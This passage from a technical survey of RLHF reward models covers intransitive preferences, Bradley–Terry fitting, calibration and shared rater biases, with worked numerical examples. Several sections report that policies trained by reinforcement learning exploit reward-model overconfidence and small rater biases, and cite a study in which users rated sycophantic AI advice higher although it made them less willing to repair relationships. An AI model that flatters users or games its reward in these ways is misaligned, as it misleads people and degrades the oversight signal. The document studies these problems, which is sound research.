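*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) explains that if raters compare every pair, checking the loops of three responses is enough. For n responses, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of the conditions on these loops are independent, so ten responses give 36 independent conditions on the 45 preference probabilities.

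A prompt with only two responses has no loops, so some pair of scores always fits it. Most preference data have only two responses per prompt, but a reward model computes all its scores with the same weights. If it represents all brief answers alike, and does the same for thorough and witty ones, the log-odds it predicts between the three kinds must sum to zero around the loop.

Random flips break the condition. With 10% of labels flipped, the earlier example has a loop sum of 0.94. Disagreement between raters can also break it, even if each rater's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A is short and accurate, B is long and accurate, and C is long and inaccurate. Half the raters care only about brevity and half only about accuracy. Each group prefers the better response with log-odds of 2 when the two differ on its criterion, and has log-odds of 0 when they don't. In the pooled labels,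 A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C are 0.80 each, which add up to 1.60, but the log-odds of A over C are 2.00. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) builds its synthetic data similarly, from types of annotator who each follow a logistic model but whose pooled preferences do not.

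### Transitivity is a weaker requirement

Preferences are transitive if, whenever most labels favour A over B and B over C, most also favour A over C. Transitivity restricts only which response wins each pair, whereas the loop condition also restricts the margin. Singh and Davidov illustrate the difference by adding a cycle of varying strength to a consistent set of preferences. The table applies their example to log-odds.

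| A over B | B over C | A over C | Loop sum | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | 0 | A, then B, then C |
| 78% | 78% | 85% | 0.75 | A, then B, then C |
| 88% | 88% | 73% | 3 | A, then B, then C |
| 98% | 98% | 27% | 9 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

Only the percentages with a loop sum of 0 fit the Bradley–Terry model, even though the majorities form a cycle only when the loop sum is 9. If all three pairs are equally common, training on the labels with a loop sum of 0 or on those with a loop sum of 3 produces the same scores, 2, 1 and 0. When the loop sum is 3, the model therefore predicts 73% where the true figure is 88%, and 88% where it is 73%.

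*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next. This condition applies when the scores only have to rank each pair as the majority does. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

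Even when scores with the right order exist, training may not find them. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo scores fail to recover the order in some simple transitive games.

### What training finds instead

The loss still has a minimum when the loop sums are not zero. Xing shows where it lies when the log-odds are small. Near zero the logistic curve is almost straight, with σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. For a pair with log-odds ℓ and score gap d, the slope of the loss, σ(d) − p, is therefore about (d − ℓ)/4, which is the slope of (d − ℓ)²/8. Minimising the loss is then nearly the same as minimising

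Σ w(i, j) · ( ℓ(i, j) − [r(i) − r(j)] )²

where w(i, j) is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. This is a weighted least-squares fit, or in geometric terms a projection. It splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot, and it discards the cyclic part.

Xing gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. A is the best of three responses and C is the worst, but raters pay much more attention to the difference between B and C than to the others. The log-odds are 1 unit for A over B, 1 unit for A over C and 5 units for B over C, where the unit is some small number. Suppose raters compare all three pairs equally often. With C's score set to 0, and a and b as the scores of A and B, the sum to minimise is

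(1 − [a − b])² + (1 − a)² + (5 − b)²

Setting its slopes to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4, so a = 8/3 and b = 10/3.

| Pair | Log-odds | Fitted score gap | Log-odds minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 8/3 | −5/3 |

B outranks A, although a majority prefers A to B and every other majority also favours the better response. The loop sum is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, and the fit spreads this inconsistency equally over the three pairs. When all pairs are equally common, a response's fitted score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses, so B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The scores are 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C, the same as before with a different zero.

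The reversal also occurs without the approximation. With a unit of 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Minimizing the loss exactly gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11, the same order as their Borda counts of 60% and 64%. With a unit above about 0.63, A scores higher than B, because B already beats C 96% of the time and a larger unit can raise that rate only slightly.

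### The scores depend on which pairs raters compare

Now suppose raters compare B with C w times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The last term of the sum gets a weight of w, and the solution becomes

a − b = (1 − 3w) / (1 + 2w)

A therefore stays ahead of B only if w is below one third.

| Comparisons of B with C, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
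| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One tenth as many | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| One third as many | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Equally many | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Ten times as many | 3.38 | 4.76 |

The raters' preferences are the same throughout the table. The mix of comparisons affects how precisely the developer can estimate the scores and, only when the loop sums are not zero, also changes the values being estimated. This holds for large log-odds too, because the divergence that Pukdee and colleagues derive weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

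The mix depends largely on which language model wrote the responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a developer who alternates between training the language model and collecting new labels changes the mix each time. They conclude that the reward model then has to be relearned from scratch. That conclusion is too strong if the loop sums are close to zero.

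*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove this dependence when ranking language models. The method estimates the preference probability of every pair, then fits scores to the log-odds, weighting all pairs equally however often each appears in the data. This gives the scores a fixed definition, but equal weighting is itself a choice, and in Xing's example it puts B first.

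### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested the loop condition on public votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, with 43 independent loops. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds.

Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic part, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from them. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and a share as large as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008). The result held when each pair needed at least 50 or 200 votes, but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model. No single loop stood out, so the evidence is the total cyclic share.

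The misfit reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. The best scores do worse than the observed win rates by 0.0034 bits per vote, which is about the loss from predicting 50% for a pair whose true win rate is 53.4%. Part of that gap is noise, and a rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits.

The items in this test are models, and many voters compared each pair on many prompts. Pooling these comparisons could create nonzero loop sums even if scores fitted every voter's choices on every prompt, as in the example with length and accuracy. The test therefore rejects a single score for each model but provides only indirect evidence about scores for responses.

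A similar test on responses would need many votes on each pair in a loop. In the length and accuracy example, the loop sum is −0.40, and reducing its standard error to half the size of the sum would take about 480 votes on each of the three pairs, far more than preference data sets usually have. Pooling many loops would improve precision, but no such test on human labels seems to have been published.

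Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked for cycles among individual answers, using language models as judges. GPT-4o's verdicts on three answers to a question formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%. Random choices would form one in 25%. Noisy choices form cycles even when the loop condition holds, so these rates do not show that it fails. For example, a rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three answers, would produce a cycle 12.7% of the time.

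### Models that score pairs directly

A general preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, without scoring either one separately. It can therefore represent cycles. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it also learns the correct probability for each pair, whatever the mix of comparisons. Munos and colleagues note that a real model will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those in its training data.

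A network that reads both responses together has to run once for every pair, or 4,950 times to compare 100 responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids this by computing a list of numbers once for each response, then combining the lists for any pair with a fixed formula. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds for a pair are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses 120° apart form a cycle, and if the constant of proportionality is 0.8, each beats the next one with probability 2/3. The same probabilities arise when three equal groups of raters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

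The circle can't always represent ordinary quality differences, however. A point beats only the points in the half-circle on one side of it, so no fourth response can beat all three members of the cycle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that longer lists help, but that for any fixed length there is still some cycle for which no response can beat all the members. Their model adds an ordinary score gap to the cyclic term, so a response with a large enough score can beat a whole cycle. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, their model improved accuracy by 1.23% with a small base model. Their direct test of mixed cyclic and transitive preferences used synthetic data.

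Without scores, a developer also needs a new training goal. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses raters prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. For the three equal groups, this policy gives each response a third of the time. In a similar example in their paper, a slight change in the size of one group causes a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry score to switch completely from one response to another, while the equilibrium barely changes. The usual penalty for departing from a reference model would also make that switch more gradual. In their summarisation experiment, the best equilibrium method won 59.8% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model, according to a language model judge. They caution that the comparison was not designed to show which approach is better.

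Developers who keep a single score can argue that most inconsistency is not worth modelling. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes the cyclic part of crowdsourced comparisons as mainly noise and outliers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly intransitive preferences, and corrects or down-weights labels in cycles that contradict a reward model checked against human-verified data. Changing the labels this way is sensible if the cycles come from mistakes, but it would also erase cycles that come from real disagreement.

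The Arena test supports this reply, since a general preference model could improve on the scores by at most a few thousandths of a bit per vote. But scores can fit almost as well on average and still put close pairs in the wrong order. In Xing's three-item example with a unit of 0.1, the scores lose only about 0.005 bits per comparison, yet they put B above A. The error is mild, because raters prefer A to B only 52.5% of the time and the scores predict 48.3%. A single score is therefore a reasonable approximation when responses differ clearly, and least reliable when reinforcement learning depends on the order of responses that raters find almost equally good.

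## Whether trained reward models report the right probabilities

The ideal score gap for a pair is the log-odds of the raters' preference. A trained network's gap can be far from this value, because most pairs have only one label, and one label gives almost no information about a probability.

### Gaps that grow without limit

Suppose a pair has a single label, which favours A. The loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the scores, A's minus B's. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It always falls as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. A network flexible enough to memorise its labels can keep lowering the training loss by pushing every gap towards infinity.

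The gap d grows more slowly as it widens, because the slope of the loss, −1/(1 + e^d), approaches zero. If training adjusted the gap directly, in steps proportional to this slope, the gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training would add about 2.3 to it.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much damage one label can do. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Raters make 1,000 comparisons between the best response and the second, but only one between the best and the third. The best response has a 73% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the fitted model puts it infinitely far above the third response. If it loses, the model puts the third response infinitely far above it, despite the 1,000 other labels.

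Now suppose there are 1,000 similar pairs, each comparing a short answer with a long one. On every pair, raters choose the short answer 70% of the time. The data contain one label per pair, 700 for the short answer and 300 for the long one. The table compares a network that treats all the pairs alike with one that memorises each pair's label. The new labels in the table come from asking raters about the same pairs again.

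| Network | Score gap in favour of the short answer | Loss on training labels | Loss on new labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools the pairs | 0.85 on every pair | 0.61 | 0.61 | 70% |
| Memorises the labels | 5 on 700 pairs, −5 on 300 | 0.007 | 2.11 | 58% |
| Memorises them and trains for longer | 10 on 700 pairs, −10 on 300 | 0.00005 | 4.20 | 58% |

The pooled gap, log(700/300), is correct. The memorising network fits its training labels far better, but its gap has the wrong sign on 300 pairs, and its predicted probabilities for all of them are close to 0 or 1. Further training doubles its loss on new labels without changing its accuracy.

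### What keeps the gaps finite

The main protection is the network's shared weights, which make it hard to give some of the 1,000 similar pairs a gap of 5 and others a gap of −5.

Developers also limit how long the network trains. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) follows this practice and also caps the size of each update. It chooses the learning rate based on the logistic loss on 512 comparisons from prompts outside the training and test sets. Early stopping uses the same kind of check to decide when to end training.

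A penalty on large weights keeps scores small too. The effect is easiest to calculate for a penalty on the gap itself, (λ/2)·d², added to the loss for each label. For a pair with one label, the best gap is 1.63 (a prediction of 84%) if λ is 0.1, 3.36 (97%) if λ is 0.01 and 5.25 (99.5%) if λ is 0.001. The penalty has much less effect on the 1,000 pooled pairs, where a λ of 0.01 only moves the gap from 0.85 to 0.81.

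The size of a reward model's scores depends partly on the training method, especially for kinds of response that are rare in the data. Two reward models trained on the same labels could rank responses identically but have very different gaps between their scores.

Zhu and colleagues propose moving every label towards the model's current prediction after each training epoch. A pair that raters compared many times reaches roughly the right score gap before its labels change much. A rarely compared pair gets few updates, so its label moves towards even odds before the gap has grown wide. This prevents extreme scores, but it also discards most of the information in rare comparisons.

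### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, labelers should prefer that response 80% of the time.

To check this, researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed share of wins. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

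ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) · |observed share − average prediction|

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, and 58% of them come true. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 90%, and 75% of those come true. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

Preference data usually list the chosen response first, so the first response would always win. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders. Other researchers measure how often the higher-scoring response is the chosen one.

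Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, whereas calibration also depends on its size. Tripling the pooled network's gap of 0.85 would leave its accuracy at 70% but raise its prediction from 70% to 93% and its ECE from 0 to 0.23.

A reward model can have a low ECE even when its individual predictions are wrong, because errors within a bin can cancel out. The network described earlier gave every pair a gap of 1.10, which is a predicted probability of 0.75, when the true probability was 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.6 for the rest. The true probabilities average 0.75, so its ECE is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.15.

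*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a Bradley–Terry reward model's output is not a calibrated probability. This is true of a single score, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. However, the difference between two scores implies a probability that one response is preferred over the other, and a developer can test whether that probability is calibrated.

### Correcting the unit

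Temperature scaling divides every gap d by the same positive number T, so the predicted probability becomes σ(d/T). The developer picks the T that minimises the logistic loss on labels kept out of training. If every gap is three times too wide, a T of 3 corrects them all. After this correction, a gap of 1 again means log-odds of 1 for labels like those used to fit T.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs and evaluates the predictions on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. *WildReward* (2026) uses a slightly more general correction, σ(a·d + b), fitted on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. For comparisons, b should be zero, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of the gap d and must turn a probability of p into 1 − p. With b = 0, the correction is temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

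Temperature scaling could improve calibration substantially. *Safety-Flag* (2026) studied language models that moderate content, where a similar problem arises although the models don't compare responses. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. A single temperature reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing their decisions, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the predictions.

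For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a wrong ranking. The memorising network with gaps of 5 and −5 needs a temperature of about 15.5, which lowers its predictions to 58%, the same as its accuracy. Its loss on new labels falls from 2.11 to 0.68, which is still higher than the pooled network's 0.61. The difference comes from the 300 pairs whose gaps still have the wrong sign.

### Results for reward models

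Early calibration plots were encouraging. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted how often the higher-scoring response won at each score gap, alongside the logistic curve. A reward model trained and tested on helpfulness labels followed the curve closely, while one trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly underconfident.

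Accuracy was also lower on pairs in which both responses had high scores. Such responses tend to have similar scores, so the model's probabilities for these pairs should be closer to 50%, and lower accuracy is not in itself miscalibration.

*RewardUQ* tested newer models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It trained them for one epoch on each of three preference data sets and evaluated them on RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as better. ECE was mostly below 0.10. The smaller models made many predictions close to 50% and were slightly overconfident when they made stronger ones. However, *RewardUQ* selected its training settings partly for an ECE below 0.05 on held-out labels from one of the data sets, so a typical reward model may do worse.

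Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of existing Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one marked answer. They turned the four scores into probabilities with Luce's rule and sorted the predictions into ten bins. (The formula in the paper uses the raw scores as strengths instead of their exponentials. This must be a misprint if the models' scores can be negative, since it could give negative probabilities.)

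Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* found the same pattern on RewardBench. Its baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%, while its best model had 90.9% and 5.2%. Some of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model's average confidence stays at 95%, raising its accuracy from 70% to 90% reduces its overconfidence from 25 points to 5.

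### Raters' agreement and marked answers

These studies used two standards of calibration. Bai and colleagues compared predictions with raters' choices, whereas RewardBench compares them with the answer its makers marked as better, so a model can meet one standard and fail the other.

Suppose that on each of 1,000 pairs, 70% of raters prefer the marked answer.

| Predicted probability of the marked answer | Calibration error for raters' labels | Calibration error for marked answers |
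|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 30 points |
| 99% | 29 points | 1 point |

If 70% of raters prefer an answer, a model that predicts 70% is exactly right about the raters, but it looks badly underconfident on the benchmark, where the marked answer always wins. Fitting a temperature T to the benchmark would push T toward zero and the predictions toward 100%, which would make them less accurate for a developer who wants to know how raters divide.

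The labels used in training also affect calibration. With three votes on each of these pairs, 78% of majority labels would favour the marked answer, so a reward model calibrated to them would be 8 percentage points overconfident about a single rater. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) measured this effect in image classification and found an ECE of 0.082 after training on majority votes, but 0.019 after training on either the annotators' full distribution of labels or single labels drawn in the right proportions.

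*Diverging Preferences* found that reward models strongly favor one response even when raters see no difference. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice. The study's own Bradley–Terry model, trained on majority labels, gave 66% and 79%. Training on all the labels lowered these averages to 58% and 67%.

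These figures would exceed 50% anyway, because the study always measured the probability of the response the model preferred. But 67% is low for pairs raters agreed on, and 58% is high for ties. A single temperature can't correct both, because it moves either all predictions towards 50% or all of them away from it.

Bai and colleagues' reward model also made confident errors by the other standard. On comparisons that researchers had marked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the marked answer 86% of the time. In its three most confident errors, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but subtly wrong. One of the worse responses misstated how many electors choose the American president. A reward model could be well calibrated to crowdworkers' choices and still make such errors, because crowdworkers might also prefer the worse response. The researchers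 explain the error about electors differently, by noting that a person wrote the worse response and the reward model had been trained only on responses written by language models.

### Uncertainty from limited data

An ordinary reward model outputs the same two scores whether a prediction of 70% rests on many labels or very few. The standard error of log-odds estimated from n labels is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). If 700 of 1,000 labels favour the short answer, the estimated gap between the scores is 0.85, with a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.98. If 7 of 10 do, the gap is still 0.85, but the interval is from −0.5 to 2.2, so most raters could easily prefer the long answer.

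Collecting more labels reduces uncertainty from limited data but doesn't remove disagreement among raters. *RewardUQ* estimates the uncertainty from limited data by giving each response a range of plausible scores. One of its methods trains 20 small output networks from different random starting points and uses the spread of their scores. If A scores between 1.5 and 2.5 and B between 0.5 and 1.5, the central prediction is a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The plausible gap in scores runs from 0 to 2, so the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 88%. The networks' scores need a common zero, or the ranges would be too wide.

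No method was consistently best, and the language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. The bounds were usually well calibrated, with errors below 0.04, but the test is lenient because it penalises only bounds that fail to contain the observed frequency. A model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would pass. Networks trained on the same labels can also make the same mistake, in which case their scores agree and the range is misleadingly narrow.

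### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model that is calibrated on familiar responses may be miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an openly available reward model on English summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

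| What the researchers translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. The researchers then made the responses increasingly strange by replacing, inserting or deleting random words. With modest changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence also fell to match the low accuracy, so calibration became excellent. Overconfidence was therefore worst on responses that still resembled the training data. This pattern may not hold generally, because the study tested one small model from 2023 and scrambled words are a poor imitation of what a language model writes.

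Reinforcement learning causes a more relevant shift, because it trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train language models and the other only to check the results. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores. It was overconfident about responses selected for scoring well. The check may understate the problem, since both reward models could make the same errors.

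A temperature fitted to the original labels would not fix this, because the right correction changes as the language model changes. Bai and colleagues instead favour updating the reward model during training, using new comparisons of the improved language model's responses.

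## Whether the score can be read as a measure of quality

Developers often treat a reward model's score as a measure of quality, meaning how good a response is by the criterion they intend, judged with full information and attention. The score estimates the log-odds of a rater's choice, so reading it as quality requires an argument with four premises:

1. Raters judge by the intended criterion.
2. On each pair, they choose the better response more often than not.
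3. Equal log-odds mean equal differences in quality.
4. The unit of the score is the same on every prompt.

If raters apply the intended criterion and usually get it right, the better of two responses gets the higher score. If equal log-odds also mean equal differences in quality, a developer can compare the score gaps between answers to the stain question. To compare one of those gaps with the gap between two poems, the developer also needs one unit of score to represent the same difference in quality on both prompts.

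### Errors that raters share

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists some of the things a reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Some of these may not be part of the developer's criterion.

Suppose raters want a good answer but also give a bonus b to certain kinds of response, such as long or confident ones. Write q for quality, measured in units of the raters' noise. The log-odds that a label favours A over B are then

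log-odds = [q(A) + b(A)] − [q(B) + b(B)]

Suppose a preference depends on each response's quality q plus a bonus b, which in Xing's example comes from a taste for familiar formats or concise answers. The log-odds that one response is preferred to another are then the difference between their values of q + b. Xing proves that the score r = q + b therefore fits every preference probability exactly. The labels don't determine q and b separately, because adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting it from its bonus leaves the sum unchanged.

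Suppose three answers to the stain question, A, B and C, have qualities of 2, 1 and 0. A is short and accurate, B is very long and gives weaker advice, and C is short and vague. The table compares random flips with a bonus of 1.5 for B's length.

| | No error | 10% of labels flipped | Length bonus for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 68% | 38% |
| B over C | 73% | 68% | 92% |
| A over C | 88% | 80% | 88% |
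| Loop sum of the log-odds | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between the three answers but keep them in the right order. They can be detected because the log-odds no longer sum to zero around the loop. The bonus puts B above A but can't be detected this way, because the log-odds still sum to zero. A reward model trained on labels with the bonus would be perfectly calibrated, since raters do choose B over A 62% of the time.

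Recording which rater gave each label only partly helps to separate bias from quality. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into an average that all raters share and a personal deviation from it. The average depends only on the prompt and response, so a reward can include it, while the deviations also depend on the rater. If three raters give long answers bonuses of 1, 1.5 and 2, a developer could discover the half-point differences between them, but the average bonus of 1.5 would still look like quality.

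Raters can share errors even when they don't share tastes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions and have seen the same material can drift in the same direction. In its example, the preference probability shifts from 50% to 53%, which would add 0.12 to the score gap. That shift is too small to notice in a few hundred labels, but reinforcement learning could exploit it on every prompt where it occurs.

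### An experiment on flattering advice

To detect an error that raters share, researchers need evidence of quality other than the raters' approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) obtained such evidence in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is in the wrong. The researchers chose cases where voters had blamed the poster. They randomly assigned each participant to read an AI response that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the voters, and participants answered as if they were the poster. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

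| Change caused by the sycophantic response or model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. If a developer wants advice that helps people handle conflicts well, the ratings of flattering responses are too high. Random assignment rules out the explanation that these responses went to people who were easier to please.

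The experiments do not measure the bonus in log-odds, because each participant rated one response or conversation instead of choosing between two. They also measured people's intentions rather than their later behavior. Someone could argue that reassurance is part of good advice, although that is harder to defend in cases where most outsiders thought the user was at fault.

Collecting prompts equally from both sides of every dispute would not stop a reward model from learning this bonus for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that raters with this bias favour agreement whichever position the user takes.

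### How often raters choose the better response

Raters can also have the right criterion and misapply it. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with pairs of similar long answers, one of which contained one to three planted factual errors. Excluding ties, annotators chose the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time. This supports the premise that raters usually choose the better response, but only on average. Annotators could have done much better than 77% on most pairs and worse than chance on the rest, where the reward model would learn the wrong order.

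Style can make errors harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a confident tone reduced the log-odds of people detecting errors in a chain of reasoning by 0.49, which would lower a 50% detection rate to 38%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters who want accuracy could therefore still reward length and confidence.

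The direction of a shared error depends on who the raters are. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes by members of the public on answers from models that search the web. It added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model and found coefficients of 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations would therefore win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal one.

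Researchers who vote on answers to scientific questions behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its voters clearly favour citations that are relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé III and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons. After controlling for length and content, they found that an answer one standard deviation ahead in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. These analyses are correlational, and the two groups asked different questions. Still, a reward model trained on one group's votes might reward extra citations while a model trained on the other's penalised them, even though both fit their labels.

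A more direct method is to change one feature of a response and keep the rest the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The added features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36).

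The reward model had thus learned bonuses that people did not give when they saw the feature in isolation. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. One explanation is that structured answers are often better in other ways, and the model attributes some of that difference to the structure. A bonus can therefore enter the score even if raters don't share a bias toward the feature.

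Removing a reward model's bonus for a feature requires deciding how much that feature is worth. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two attempts to make reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Some of the preference for length was evidently justified, but the labels were not enough to determine how much.

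### What a corrected typo is worth

Even if raters share no bias and always lean towards the better response, a score gap may be a poor measure of how much better that response is. Whitfill and Slocum give the examples of a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. If raters preferred the corrected version 99% of the time in each case, both score gaps would be 4.60.

The typo could really be worth 4.60 units and the medical error far more, and the labels may be unable to measure gaps that large. If raters favour the corrected advice in 100 labels out of 100, the true probability could be 97% or 99.99%, so the gap could be 3.5 or 9.2. But if the typo is worth 4.60 units, it should be worth the same in other comparisons, which is easy to check.

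Let X and Y be two different answers to the same question, and suppose X contains a typo. Raters prefer X to Y 60% of the time, and they prefer X without its typo to X 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply:

(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1.5 × 99 = 148.5

The corrected X should therefore beat Y 99.3% of the time, which is implausible. Someone who prefers Y because it is shorter, or because it recommends a gentler detergent, will rarely change their mind over one misspelled word. The true figure is probably still about 60%.

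The table shows what happens if it is exactly 60% and a developer fits scores to all three comparisons, collected equally often.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Prediction from the first two comparisons | Prediction of scores fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Corrected X over X | 99% | 99% | 82% |
| Corrected X over Y | 60% | 99.3% | 77% |

The fitted scores put X below Y, although most raters prefer X to Y, because X loses heavily to its own corrected version. Unlike a shared bias, this failure can be detected from the labels, since the log-odds around the loop sum to 4.60 rather than zero. But a developer would see it only by collecting all three comparisons.

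The problem arises because errors are similar for similar responses. A rater who overestimates X will overestimate the corrected X by nearly the same amount, so the errors cancel when the rater compares them. Thurstone's original law of 1927 allowed for this. If the errors on A and B have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their comparison is

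√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

If both standard deviations are 1, the error in comparing two unrelated answers, for which ρ is 0, has a standard deviation of 1.41. For X and its corrected version, ρ might be 0.999, which reduces that standard deviation to 0.045. If the typo reduces utility by only 0.104, raters choose the corrected version over X 99% of the time, but over Y only 63% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model has no such correlation, so it can fit the 99% only by scoring X much lower than the corrected version.

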